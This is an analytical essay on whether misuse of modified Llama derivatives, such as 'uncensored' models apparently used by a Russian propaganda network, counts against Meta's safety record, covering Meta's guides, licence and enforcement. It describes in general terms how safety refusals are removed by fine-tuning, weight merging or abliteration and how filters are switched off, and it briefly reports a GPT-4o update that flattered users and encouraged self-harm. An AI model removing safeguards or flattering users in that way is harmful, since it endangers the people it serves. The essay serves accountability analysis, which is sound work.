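# Whether misuse of fine-tuned Llama models counts against Meta's safety record

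## Llama derivatives and the disagreement over who answers for them

Llama is a family of language models that Meta released between 2023 and 2025. Meta let people download the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how they respond, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Models with downloadable weights are called open-weight models. Anyone with a copy of Llama can run it without Meta's knowledge and can change it. A model made by changing another developer's weights is called a derivative.

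Most Llama derivatives cause no trouble, but some do. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future linked more than 300 fake websites to a Russian influence network and concluded that the network was likely writing articles with "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. An entry in the OECD's public log of AI incidents, *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), lists Llama 3 as the model involved.

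An incident log need only record this misuse, but anyone comparing AI developers' safety records must also decide whether to count it against Meta. A safety record is a judgment on what a developer did, and Meta neither ran the websites nor made the uncensored versions.

### What a modifier changes

Meta first trains a base model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The base model continues whatever text it receives, and Meta has not yet trained it to act as an assistant or decline requests. Meta then fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, to produce the instruct model. For Llama 3, Meta (2024) described training the model on examples of safe, helpful replies to risky prompts, then having people rate competing replies for quality and safety so that further training could favour the better ones. Llama 2 had sometimes declined innocent questions,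 such as how to kill a computer program, so Meta also used fine-tuning to make Llama 3 decline less often.

Training puts refusal into a model's weights, and further training can remove it. A modifier can fine-tune the model on examples that comply with every request, merge its weights with another model's, or edit the weights directly, as in a family of methods called abliteration. Refusal removal takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 altered models on unsafe prompts and found that they complied substantially more often than unaltered models, which complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average. Refusals can also be lost without bad intent. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026)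 point to research in which harmless fine-tuning also brought out harmful behaviour.

A Llama derivative may come from a model that was never trained to refuse requests. Meta published Llama 3 as both a base model and an instruction-tuned model, and offered the base model to developers whose uses "would benefit from custom policies". Someone who trains the base model to follow all instructions gets an "uncensored" Llama without undoing any of Meta's safety training. Critics cannot then say that Meta's safeguards failed, and have to object to Meta publishing the base model at all, which requires different evidence. Recorded Future names two models that the propaganda network may have used, but does not say whether either was built from the base model or the instruction-tuned one.

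The discussion so far concerns model-level safety, the protection that training puts into the weights. System-level safety is protection around the model, usually filters on what users type and what the model returns. Meta runs such filters in its own assistant, Meta AI, and gives developers a filtering model, Llama Guard, to use in theirs. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch such filters off. A propagandist could therefore run a Llama model without Llama Guard.

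### From Meta to the person harmed

Several people may be involved between the company that trained a model and the person its output hurts, and each controls something different.

| Who | What they do | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Before release: data, safety training, testing, licence terms, and whether to publish. After release: its later models, enforcement of the licence, requests to hosting sites |
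| Modifier | Alters the weights | What the derivative will do, and whether anyone else gets it |
| Redistributor | Repackages and hosts copies | What its own site lists, how it labels a model, when it takes one down |
| Deployer | Runs the derivative in a service or operation | The purpose, the filters, who has access, the off switch |
| Person harmed | Reads, receives or appears in the output | Little beyond complaining or suing |

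Meta differs from the other companies in the table because it loses most of its control over a model on the day it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because copies already on other people's machines would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering it.

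Meta's test results also don't carry over to derivatives, because a safety evaluation covers one particular set of weights and nobody has to repeat it on later versions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how this problem gets worse as people download a derivative, change it and upload it again, making it harder each time to tell who made what. A good safety score for Llama 3 is therefore no evidence that an uncensored version two or three uploads later is safe.

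One person can also hold several of these roles. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the propaganda sites, has said that he asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. If he had received the articles and used them this way, he would have been both modifier and deployer, with no redistributor to appeal to.

### Breach, shortfall and harm

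A mark against a developer's safety record could mean that the developer broke a promise, that it acted carelessly, or that people were harmed. A hypothetical developer, Alder, shows how much these differ.

Alder announces that before releasing any model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. Under pressure from a competitor, it releases one without the test. This breaches its commitment, even though nobody misuses the model or ever finds a fault in it.

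Suppose instead that Alder has promised nothing about fraud. Its engineers notice that after an afternoon of retraining, the new model can produce fluent scam letters, and Alder publishes the weights the following week without asking whether it could do anything about that. This is a shortfall because Alder's conduct fell below a reasonable standard, even though it broke no promise.

Alder could keep all its promises and test its model carefully, and two years later a gang could retrain the model on stolen correspondence and use it to cheat pensioners out of their savings. This would be a harm, meaning damage done to people, whoever caused it.

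If Recorded Future is right about the software, the propaganda network used a Llama derivative to deceive readers in several countries. Like the case of the pensioners, that is a harm regardless of what Meta did or failed to do. It is a reason to look for a breach or a shortfall at Meta, but it doesn't establish either. A commitment record covers what a developer promised about safety and whether it kept those promises, so it can include only breaches. A broader safety record can also include shortfalls, and people disagree about whether it should include harms that other people caused.

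### Two opposed answers

One view holds the person who modified the model responsible first, and whoever deployed it second, because the modifier deliberately made the model willing to write anything, against its developer's wishes. Llama's licence includes an Acceptable Use Policy that lists forbidden uses, and Meta relies on it. When Reuters reported in 2024 that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, Meta's public policy director Molly Montgomery replied that such use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, an opinion piece in Transformer, repeats her reply with scorn.

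Supporters of this view can add that closed models can have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that researchers who used fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from Llama 2 did the same to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through fine-tuning access that OpenAI sold. European law also places duties downstream. Deployers of modified models bear product liability under the EU's revised directive, and anyone who significantly modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations, though removing refusals for a few hundred dollars may well not count as significant. Supporters can also argue that it is odd to blame Meta for the harms of Llama derivatives if it gets no credit for their benefits. Hardly anyone would count the benefits to patients of Meditron, a medical Llama derivative from Yale, in Meta's safety record.

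The opposite view focuses on Meta's decision to release the models in a form it could never take back, knowing that people would alter them. Transformer's piece reports that removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200. It also reports that Meta's own researchers found that Llama 3 could automate moderately persuasive phishing, and wrote that they expected deployers to add guardrails. The deployers who matter most here are those who will not add them. Closed models also have weaknesses, as the piece concedes, but their developers can patch those weaknesses and ban accounts.

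Meta chose to release Llama's weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress that the decision to release rests on the developer's judgment alone, with no shared standard to guide it. They also show that a developer can test a model's risks before deciding. In 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run a hostile fine-tuning test, retraining the model for harm to learn how dangerous it could become. OpenAI judged that the model added no substantial danger and released it, and hundreds of abliterated versions followed. The test could not have prevented these derivatives, but it gave OpenAI a rough idea of what it was releasing.

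Both sides can base their argument on who controlled what. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, assigns liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer of the system where it occurred. That rule would make the modifier liable for the missing refusals. The paper adds that naming a downstream owner does not transfer responsibility for layers that owner cannot control. Modifiers never controlled what Meta put in the training data or whether it released the weights. Meta wrote in 2024 that there are "some measures that can only be effectively implemented by the model provider".

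Existing law offers limited help in deciding who is responsible for a modified model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that American product liability law can hold every party in the chain of commerce liable to the injured person and leave them to sort out who pays. But that rule developed around goods that reach the buyer largely unchanged, and a developer who modifies a model changes the product itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the question of who bears responsibility for harmful modification "not yet settled". Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that a Meta spokesperson declined to answer a reporter's question about developers' responsibility for downstream abuse and mentioned the company's protection tools and its Responsible Use Guide, which tells developers how to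 build safely on Llama.

The two camps largely agree on the facts, including that the modifier acted on purpose and that Meta could not recall the weights. They disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Those who blame the modifier are making a claim about who caused the harm. Those who say Meta released the model knowingly are making a claim about its conduct at the time of release, and whether that claim is true doesn't depend on whether a propagandist later downloaded the model. The serious charge against Meta is therefore that it did less than it should have, given what it knew and could have done at the time. Later misuse is evidence for that charge but does not prove it.

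### Meta's open releases

The time in question differs from one derivative to the next, so a record-keeper has to know which release a derivative came from.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first model, then spelled LLaMA, only to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use. Somebody leaked the files within days. Meta began releasing the models openly with Llama 2 in July 2023, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Llama 3, the base for the models the propaganda network likely used, came out on 18 April 2024. Meta said that day that it was still training a model with about 400 billion parameters (weights) and would decide whether to release it openly after safety evaluations. It published that model with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Llama 3.2 and 3.3 followed before the end of the year, and Llama 4 in April 2025.

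Meta then changed course, releasing its next model, Muse Spark, as a closed product in April 2026. *Life After Llama* reported that this worried developers who had built on Llama. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with the much smaller Muse Glimmer, licensed under Apache 2.0. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that standard open-source licences of this type cannot restrict fields of use. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, recommends additional guardrails and tells developers to do their own safety testing. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October 2026. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own.

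Meta has kept a stronger system, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, TechCentral.ie reported. Meta decides model by model whether to release openly, which makes it harder to describe open release as outside a developer's control.

For the propaganda network, or any case like it, the record-keeper first has to establish what Meta promised for the release in question, what it left to developers, what the licence forbade and whether Meta enforced it. The next step is to check whether the evidence shows that the harm involved a Llama derivative. If it did, the record-keeper has to judge what Meta could have foreseen and prevented before release, and then the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release added beyond what people could already do with other tools. Choosing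 a rule for dividing responsibility is worthwhile only after these steps, and the record-keeper has to apply that rule to OpenAI, Alibaba and every other developer in the comparison before reaching a verdict on Meta.

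## Reading what Meta promised and what it left to developers

A commitment record can only use promises, and Meta's promises about Llama are scattered through a much larger amount of advice. Most of that advice is in Meta's guide for people building products on Llama. The Llama 2 edition is the *Responsible Use Guide* (2023). In 2024 Meta published new editions under the same title for Llama 3 in April, Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 in September. It changed the title with Llama 4 in 2025, and the current version is the *Developer Use Guide*.

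### Promises, instructions and predictions

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, publishes three sentences about fraud. "We will test every model for fraud before release" is a promise, because it concerns Alder's own conduct and somebody could later show that Alder skipped a test. "Developers should test their products for fraud" is an instruction, and Alder does not break it when other people ignore it. "We expect developers to catch most fraud" is a prediction, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking their word.

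Developers also report past work, as in "We tested this model for fraud in March." A false report would count heavily against Alder, even though a report, unlike a promise, can't be broken.

A record-keeper can sort a sentence by asking who has to act, and then what evidence would show that they had not. The verb is a poor guide, because "will" introduces both promises and predictions, and a company can say it is committed to something so vague that no conduct would breach it. "Expect" is harder still, because it can express an order, as when a manager expects the staff at nine, or a prediction, as when a forecaster expects rain.

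### The guide's four stages

Meta divides the work of building a safe product into four stages, and the developer building on Llama carries out all of them.

The developer begins by choosing a use case, such as customer support, and writing a content policy that states what the product may produce. Since 2024 Meta has also warned about trade-offs at this stage, which it leaves the developer to balance. A product with a policy against helping scammers could refuse to explain how a Ponzi scheme works, but it may then also turn away someone asking how to avoid identity theft.

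The next step is model-level alignment, in which the developer collects examples suited to the product, fine-tunes the model on them, and tests the result with benchmarks, human raters and red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output. Meta recommends that anyone who starts from the base model tune it first to make unsafe output less likely.

Developers add filters at the system level. Meta explains that one filter cannot suit every product because a word that is sexually suggestive in one setting may be ordinary in a medical one. It also warns that safeguards trained into a model "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted".

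Finally, the developer gives users a way to report bad answers, reviews the reports, and tells users they are dealing with an AI. The reports go to whoever runs the product, not to Meta.

Meta supplies free tools for the filtering. Llama Guard 3 checks prompts and responses against a standard list of hazards, Prompt Guard looks for inputs written to trick the model, and Code Shield catches insecure code. All of them are optional. In the July 2024 guide, Meta recommends Llama Guard "as a starting point" and says Code Shield "can be used". Meta uses firmer wording in *Developer use guide resources*, a web page that goes with the current guide, where it tells developers "you should deploy appropriate system level safeguards". This is still an instruction to the developer, and Meta attaches no check or penalty to it there. A safety record can credit Meta for giving the tools away, but they protect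 a deployer only from its own users.

### Ten sentences, sorted

The sentences in this table come from five editions of the guide. The selection favours places where Meta writes about itself, so instructions make up less of the table than of the guide.

| Meta's words | Where | Kind | What a record-keeper can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "committed to fostering more open exchange of safety research and tools" | Meta, Llama 2 guide | Promise | Look for published tools and research. Meta set no amount or date, so a breach would be hard to show |
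| "we applied considerable safety mitigations to the fine-tuned versions of the model" | Meta, Llama 2 guide | Report | Check it against Meta's research paper. It covers the instruct models only |
| developers "will also play a critical role" | Meta, Llama 2 guide | Prediction in form, instruction in effect | Record how Meta divided the work |
| "please help keep our communities safe by using our reporting resources" | Meta, Llama 2 guide | Instruction to the public | Ask whether Meta acted on reports. It did not promise here to do so |
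| a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat" | Meta, Llama 3 guide | Prediction ("we envision") | Record how Meta divided the work |
| "will come with a default safety configuration that can be customized" | Meta, Llama 3.1 guide | Promise | Check whether Meta's own Llama 3.1 software shipped with one |
| "Developers are expected to deploy system safeguards relevant to the tools they integrate" | Meta, Llama 3.1 guide | Instruction | Hold the deployer to it |
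| "These instances may increase as generative AI tools become more accessible" | Meta, Llama 3.1 guide, and the other editions from 2023 and 2024 | Prediction | Use it as evidence of what Meta foresaw |
| "Developers are responsible for deploying additional filters to prevent the upload of illegal images" | Meta, Llama 3.2 guide | Instruction | Hold the deployer to it |
| "recommends following the Developer Use Guide" | Meta, Llama 4 guide page | Instruction | Treat the whole guide as advice |

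Only two of the ten are promises, and Meta could keep both without much trouble. It has published safety tools. Any developer could switch off the default configuration in Meta's Llama 3.1 software without putting Meta in breach. Neither promise covers what happens to Llama's weights after someone alters them.

Meta's prediction about misuse may matter more to the final judgment than either promise. In its guide to a model it was making widely accessible, Meta acknowledged that cases of people creating or spreading illegal, hateful or otherwise objectionable content had already surfaced online, and said it expected that wider access to AI tools could bring more. This broke no promise, but Meta would struggle to argue later that such misuse was a surprise.

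### What changed between editions

The division of safety work between Meta and developers stayed much the same from 2023 to 2024, but Meta described it differently. In the Llama 2 guide, Meta wrote that developers using open models "will similarly need to ensure that their products are safe". In the same passage from the Llama 3 edition onward, it wrote that they "will have more power to ensure that their products are safe", presenting the duty as a benefit of openness.

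Meta's own contribution grew in the meantime. The 2023 edition sent developers who needed filters to other people's products, such as Microsoft's content-filtering service and a public list of offensive words. With Llama 3, Meta offered Llama Guard 2 and wrote that it was "beginning to extend" its layered approach to safety to open models. Meta was acknowledging a delay, since it was already adding safety measures at several points in its own AI products in 2023 but only began doing the equivalent for open models the following year.

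The 2023 and April 2024 editions end with addresses for reporting risky output and violations of the Acceptable Use Policy. The July edition also drops these addresses, along with the section that contained Meta's commitment to sharing safety research and tools. Meta may have kept the channels open, and its resources page still has a link for reporting harmful output. But a developer who read only the newer guide would not have learned where to report a misused derivative.

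The September edition no longer mentions the driver's seat or the default configuration. It also drops a July passage that let developers fine-tune Llama 3.1 for unsupported languages if they followed the licence, and made them responsible for doing so safely. That passage was one of the few places where Meta tied an altered model to a specific condition. The September edition adds guidance on images, including the instruction on illegal uploads, and Meta added material on AI agents for Llama 4.

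A record-keeper should therefore quote the edition that accompanied the misused model. The propaganda network that Recorded Future described used Llama 3, which came out in April 2024, so the April edition applies, and nobody can hold Meta to a default configuration that it announced three months later.

### Developers who do not want to be safe

Meta wrote the guide for developers who want their products to be safe. The propaganda network shows how little the four stages do when a developer doesn't want that. The operator's use case is deception, so he can write a content policy that permits it, fine-tune the model for it, and leave out the filters. Readers of his fake news sites are unlikely to know that a model wrote the articles, and any complaints would go to him.

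In the guide, Meta uses "bad actors" to mean people outside the developer's product who try to extract private information from it or prompt it into writing malicious code. Meta always describes the developer as defending against them and does not discuss developers who are bad actors themselves.

Meta's treatment of fine-tuning is similarly one-sided. Meta writes that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations" and names overfitting, privacy and security among its risks, but doesn't mention that the model can lose its refusals. This omission affects honest developers too, since fine-tuning can remove refusals by accident. Those who followed Meta's advice to test the fine-tuned model against safety benchmarks would have a fair chance of noticing, but Meta could still have warned them in one sentence.

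In *Responsible Use* (2023), the American think tank New America criticized the Llama 2 edition of the guide, saying that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and that even those with the best intentions might struggle to act responsibly. It wanted worked examples, more technical detail, and more than one paragraph on choosing a use case. The choice matters because a chatbot that only answers questions about colleges, for instance, can reject everything else, which leaves its developer far fewer kinds of abuse to anticipate.

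Meta partly addressed this in 2024 by adding the Ponzi scheme example and a link to a standard list of hazards, though it barely changed the paragraph on choosing a use case. New America wrote that expecting developers to imagine abuse, test for it and guard against it was "a lot to ask, but it is not too much". It criticized the quality of the help Meta gave them, but better help would not have stopped the propaganda network.

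Meta's reason for leaving so much to developers is an approach it calls layered safety. Some protections added early in training can make a model worse, including less safe, and some risks are easier to handle later, when developers know what the product is for. Meta argues that if it filtered all the unsafe material out of the training data, the model might not recognise such material well enough to handle it. New America similarly argues that a model that has never seen violent language cannot follow an instruction to avoid it. A hospital and a children's game also need different filters, and Meta cannot build both into one set of weights.

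This is a good argument for dividing work among people who all intend to do their share. It fails when one of them does not, because the later layers exist only if the deployer builds them. Without them, the only safeguard left is the safety training in the weights, which a modifier can cheaply remove. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view of open weights in *Public Safety*. A company that hosts its own model can moderate the data that people send it and add safety examples when customers fine-tune it, but the agency concluded that these methods "do not reliably work" once the weights are widely available.

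The same difficulty affects the expectation in Meta's phishing research, which Transformer's opinion piece criticised, that deployers would add guardrails. As an instruction to honest companies, it matches the line in the July guide that developers "are expected to deploy system safeguards". But it was bound to be wrong as a prediction about everyone who would download Llama 3, because phishing gangs would not add safeguards against their own use. A defence of Meta that relies on this expectation needs the prediction to be true, but Meta can reasonably claim only that it gave the instruction.

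The guide does not address hostile modification, but this is not a breach, because a guide for honest developers need not also deter criminals, and Meta dealt with forbidden uses in the licence. The guide is therefore not evidence that Meta had an answer to hostile modification, and anyone assessing Meta's safety record has to look for that answer elsewhere.

### Altered models in Meta's other commitments

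In answers to the British government in October 2023, before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta said it had advised developers on how to fine-tune Llama 2 models "for safety as they adapt them to their use cases" (Meta, 2023). It also wanted to avoid "undue restrictions" on how others used the model. Meta assumed in both statements that people would alter Llama, but it did not commit in either to doing anything about alterations that made it less safe.

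The government also asked how companies monitored their models for patterns of misuse after release. Meta replied only "See response above". The previous answer listed feedback tools in Meta's own apps and the addresses where outsiders could report problems with Llama 2, including violations of the Acceptable Use Policy. Relying on outsiders was realistic, because Meta cannot watch what people do with a model on their own computers. But Meta did not promise in its reply to look for misuse, even in public places such as the sites where people post uncensored derivatives.

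The submission does contain a firm promise about unreleased weights. Meta committed to give access only to staff whose jobs required it and to run an insider-threat programme, for models covered by the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House that July. Someone assessing Meta's safety record could check its conduct against this, but for an open-weight model the promise stops applying on the day of release.

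Meta signed a further set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in Seoul in May 2024, and published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to meet them. In the framework, Meta (2025) promised not to release a model that would give significant help towards a catastrophic outcome unless it could first reduce the risk. In a sentence directly relevant to derivatives, Meta wrote that it designs its evaluations to account for how it will release a model, "including assessing how its capabilities might be enhanced".

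That sentence counts as a promise because it describes Meta's own practice, and evidence could show that Meta had not followed it. But the wording is loose. A hostile fine-tuning test would satisfy it, and so might a test in which Meta gave the model better tools without changing its weights. "Capabilities" is also ambiguous, because removing refusals mainly makes a model more willing and may not add to what it is able to do. A record-keeper therefore could not declare a breach merely because Meta had never tested a version with its refusals removed.

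The framework is also narrow. It applied to Meta's "forthcoming most advanced models", so it came too late for Llama 3. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and only outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools. It excludes propaganda, ordinary fraud and sexual content, although people have mostly blamed Llama derivatives for these kinds of misuse. Meta mentions its Responsible Use Guides in the framework as a form of transparency towards deployers.

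A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the framework's examples of mitigation "not promising". The examples include fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, blocking access by country, and releasing a model in stages. Neither fine-tuning nor a filter constrains someone who modifies the model, and a country block doesn't stop people from using a copy that someone passes on to them. Staged release is the most useful of the four, since Meta can still stop before it publishes the weights.

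Meta responds to such worries by arguing that openness itself reduces risk. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that independent assessments by outsiders help Meta anticipate and mitigate risks. Those assessments could plausibly help with its next model, but they do nothing about copies of the current one.

In April 2026 Meta announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new text, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the sentence about enhanced capabilities almost unchanged, but the sentences around it are more useful to someone keeping a safety record. Meta now says its risk assessments "typically use a version of the Frontier AI before safety mitigations have been applied". A model without safety mitigations is much closer to an uncensored derivative than the finished instruct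 model is. The match is still imperfect because a modifier can also train in new knowledge. The word "typically" also allows Meta to make exceptions.

Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report, its account of a model's catastrophic risks and safeguards, for every frontier release, and to update it promptly when circumstances materially change its assessment, such as a move from closed deployment to open release. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (August 2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, until then available only through Meta's products and its interface for developers. If Meta does this, a record-keeper can check whether it published an updated report and whether the report covers what people might do to the weights.

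Another of Meta's examples is a model's involvement in "a major incident". Meta does not explain there whether an incident involving a derivative would count. If it would not, Meta would not have to update its report on an open-weight model in cases where outsiders had shown the model to be dangerous. Until Meta clarifies this, a record-keeper should note the ambiguity rather than mark a missing update as a breach.

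### Mistaking advice for a promise, and a disclaimer for a duty done

Meta advised developers in its guide to add filters, but it never promised that every product built on Llama would have one. A scammer who runs Llama without a filter has ignored that advice, so a critic would be wrong to record the scam as a broken promise by Meta. The critic may still have a case that Meta should not have depended on advice, but that would be a claim of shortfall and needs evidence about what else Meta could have done. Mistaking advice for a promise can also flatter Meta, because a reader impressed by the four stages may credit the company with red teaming and user reporting that it only recommended to others.

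Meta's defenders risk a different error, treating a disclaimer as proof that Meta did its part. In its advice on coding products, Meta tells developers that they are "ultimately responsible" for safeguards against people who prompt the model to write malware. This can be a sensible way to divide work between companies that have both accepted the arrangement, but it cannot bind the person who later loses money to the malware and never agreed to anything. It also doesn't reduce the risk from a developer who would ignore it anyway. If Alder knows that an afternoon of retraining will make its model write scam letters, adding "developers are responsible for preventing fraud" to the download page does not reduce its shortfall.

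A disclaimer is fair when the person receiving it is better placed to do the work. Meta's instruction to filter out illegal image uploads meets this standard because only the deployer sees what users upload. Testing how a model behaves after someone retrains it for harm does not, because developers cannot do that before release, when they do not yet have the weights.

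## Checking what the licence forbids and whether Meta enforces it

Meta addressed hostile users in the Llama Community License, a contract that binds anyone who uses or distributes the model, whether or not they clicked "I Accept". The contract includes the Acceptable Use Policy. Both documents change between releases, as the developer guide does, and the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* is the version that applies to the propaganda network.

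### What a modifier may and may not do

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets anyone modify the model for free, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which need separate permission. Whoever makes a derivative owns it, though Meta keeps its rights in the original.

The Llama 3 policy forbids certain uses of the model but not removing its refusals, so someone who removes them only to study the result has not broken the policy. This weakens the argument that everyone who modified a Llama model acted against Meta's wishes, because Meta could have forbidden the modification and didn't. Meta added a ban on deliberately removing safety measures in its Llama 3.2 policy, so the same act can be a violation with one release and permitted with another.

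Most of the harms that people blame on derivatives are on Llama 3's list of prohibited uses. Users agree not to use the model for crime, malware, fraud, spam, disinformation or military purposes, and not to pass its output off as human writing. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines disinformation broadly enough to include false information that misleads people unintentionally, so the fake news sites clearly qualify. The policy also forbids exploiting children, sexual solicitation and illegally distributing obscene material to minors, but it has no general ban on sexual material for adults, so a derivative trained for erotic role-play may not violate it.

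Users also agree not to "allow others to use" the model for anything on the list, a phrase already in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta could argue that a modifier who uploads a version of Llama 3 that obeys every request is allowing others to commit fraud with it. The modifier could reply that Meta did much the same by publishing a base model never trained to refuse. By the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta had added a clause against using the model with other tools or models "designed to generate unlawful content". This might apply to someone who merges Llama with a model built for crime, but probably not to someone who only makes Llama more compliant.

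Refusal training was also the closest Meta came to enforcing the policy automatically. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of developers' rules, points out that the risks Meta targeted in Llama 2's safety training, such as terrorism, defamation and unqualified medical advice, correspond to the uses its policy forbids. When an instruct model refuses to write a defamatory article, it enforces part of the policy on the user's own computer. Once someone modifies the model to remove the refusals, only the written rule remains, and Meta has to discover violations for itself.

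### Passing the terms on

Anyone who shares a derivative must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama", and some people do. One derivative, Bode, comes with Meta's policy republished as the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which keeps Meta's address for reporting violations.

Anyone who distributes a fine-tuned Llama model must also put "Llama" at the start of its name. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows that Meta shortened the required prefix from "Llama 3" to "Llama" with the 3.1 release. Someone who follows this rule when releasing an uncensored model puts Meta's brand on a model that Meta would probably rather disown, while ignoring the rule makes the model harder to connect to Meta.

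### Whom Meta could act against

Meta's practical options depend on whom it is dealing with. The table shows how the main clauses apply to the three kinds of people most likely to be involved in a harmful derivative.

| Clause | A modifier who uploads a derivative | A redistributor | An anonymous deployer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Covers what they do with the model, and perhaps what they allow others to do. Under the Llama 3.2 policy, removing safety measures is enough | Meta would have to argue that hosting the model allows others to misuse it | Covers fraud and propaganda directly |
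| Licence copy, "Built with Llama" and the name | Meta can check the download page | Meta can check the licence copy and notices on the site | Does not apply if they publish only the model's output |
| Termination | Meta can withdraw permission and demand deletion | Meta can withdraw permission and ask for the file to come down | Meta must first find out who they are |
| Compensation for claims against Meta | Meta can demand it if someone sues over the derivative | The same | Worth little unless Meta can identify them and collect |
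| Reporting address | Anyone who finds the upload can report it | The same | Readers may not know that Llama was involved |

Meta can enforce the licence most easily against redistributors, because they have an address and a business to protect. Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a site where many people share models, among the partners that host Llama. It could write to any of them about a particular derivative, but a takedown would leave existing copies in place.

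The licence is hardest to enforce against an anonymous deployer. Dougan, who very likely runs the propaganda sites, is in Moscow, and the licence gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. Meta could sue him in California and might win, but he could ignore the judgment. Meta would also struggle to prove what software he runs, since it acknowledges that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model.

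Even when Meta knows who broke the terms, the licence does not require it to act. After a breach, such as using Llama for fraud, Meta "may terminate" the agreement. If it does, the licensee must delete the Llama materials. The terms are stricter where they protect Meta legally. The licence ends automatically on the day a licensee sues anyone, including Meta, claiming that Llama infringes the licensee's intellectual property.

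### One journalist's search for enforcement

The publication Transformer asked Meta in November 2024 how, and how often, it enforced Llama's terms. Meta did not respond, and Transformer found no public case of enforcement, including against uncensored derivatives or sites hosting them.

This evidence is useful but limited, because one journalist's search cannot rule out a private email to a hosting site or a file removed without explanation. The search also predates Llama 4 and Recorded Future's 2025 report on the propaganda network. A safety record can therefore say that a journalist had found no public enforcement as of November 2024 and that Meta cited none when asked, but no one has shown that Meta never enforces its licence.

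A record-keeper can also look for traces of enforcement. GitHub publishes the copyright notices it receives, and lawsuits in California appear in public court records. Hosting sites sometimes leave a notice on the page of a model they have removed. Only Meta can count the reports of violations sent to its address, but it could publish the number and what it did about them.

The 2023 leak needs a separate search because whoever posted the first LLaMA's files had no right to share them. Any takedown notices from the leak would show Meta defending its control over who could have the model, but not whether it policed what people did with a model they had lawfully downloaded, which is what matters for nearly every later derivative.

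### Chinese and American military use

When Reuters reported that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, Meta called the use unauthorised and contrary to its policy. The Llama 3 policy does prohibit military, warfare and espionage uses. But the part of Meta's statement that Transformer quotes does not mention ending anyone's licence or asking a host to remove anything.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and the private companies working with them could use Llama for defence and national security, according to Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI*. The exception reportedly extended to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta called these uses "responsible and ethical". Business Standard wrote that the decision appeared to go against Meta's own policy, and Transformer saw the timing as a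 clear attempt to distract from the Chinese story.

The charge that Meta contravened its policy fails as a matter of contract. The policy binds people who receive Llama, and Meta, as the owner, can allow one customer what it forbids another. Meta invites government agencies to request permission for uses the policy prohibits, considers each request individually, and does not breach the policy by granting one.

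Before November 2024, a defender of Meta could cite the military clause as evidence that the company did not want Llama used in weapons work at all. After Meta made the exception, the clause meant that armed forces needed its permission. Meta may have good reasons for trusting some governments over others, but people assessing its safety record should not credit it with a principled ban on military use.

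### Does the policy have any force?

Transformer argues that the policy "has no teeth", because Meta cannot stop anyone from using weights they already have. It quotes a letter to Mark Zuckerberg in which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". The article accepts that the benefits of releasing weights might well outweigh the harms, but objects that Meta presents its rules as protection when they mainly give it political cover.

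Meta comes closest to replying in its FAQ, which describes the licence as one with "protections in place to help address potential misuse". That claim is strongest for companies, which have lawyers and customers and cannot easily ignore a contract. In one of Meta's examples, an electric company is considering using Llama to help run the grid for the city of Burlington. The policy forbids this, and an ordinary utility would probably comply without Meta having to do anything. Rules can prevent misuse this way without producing enforcement cases for a journalist to find.

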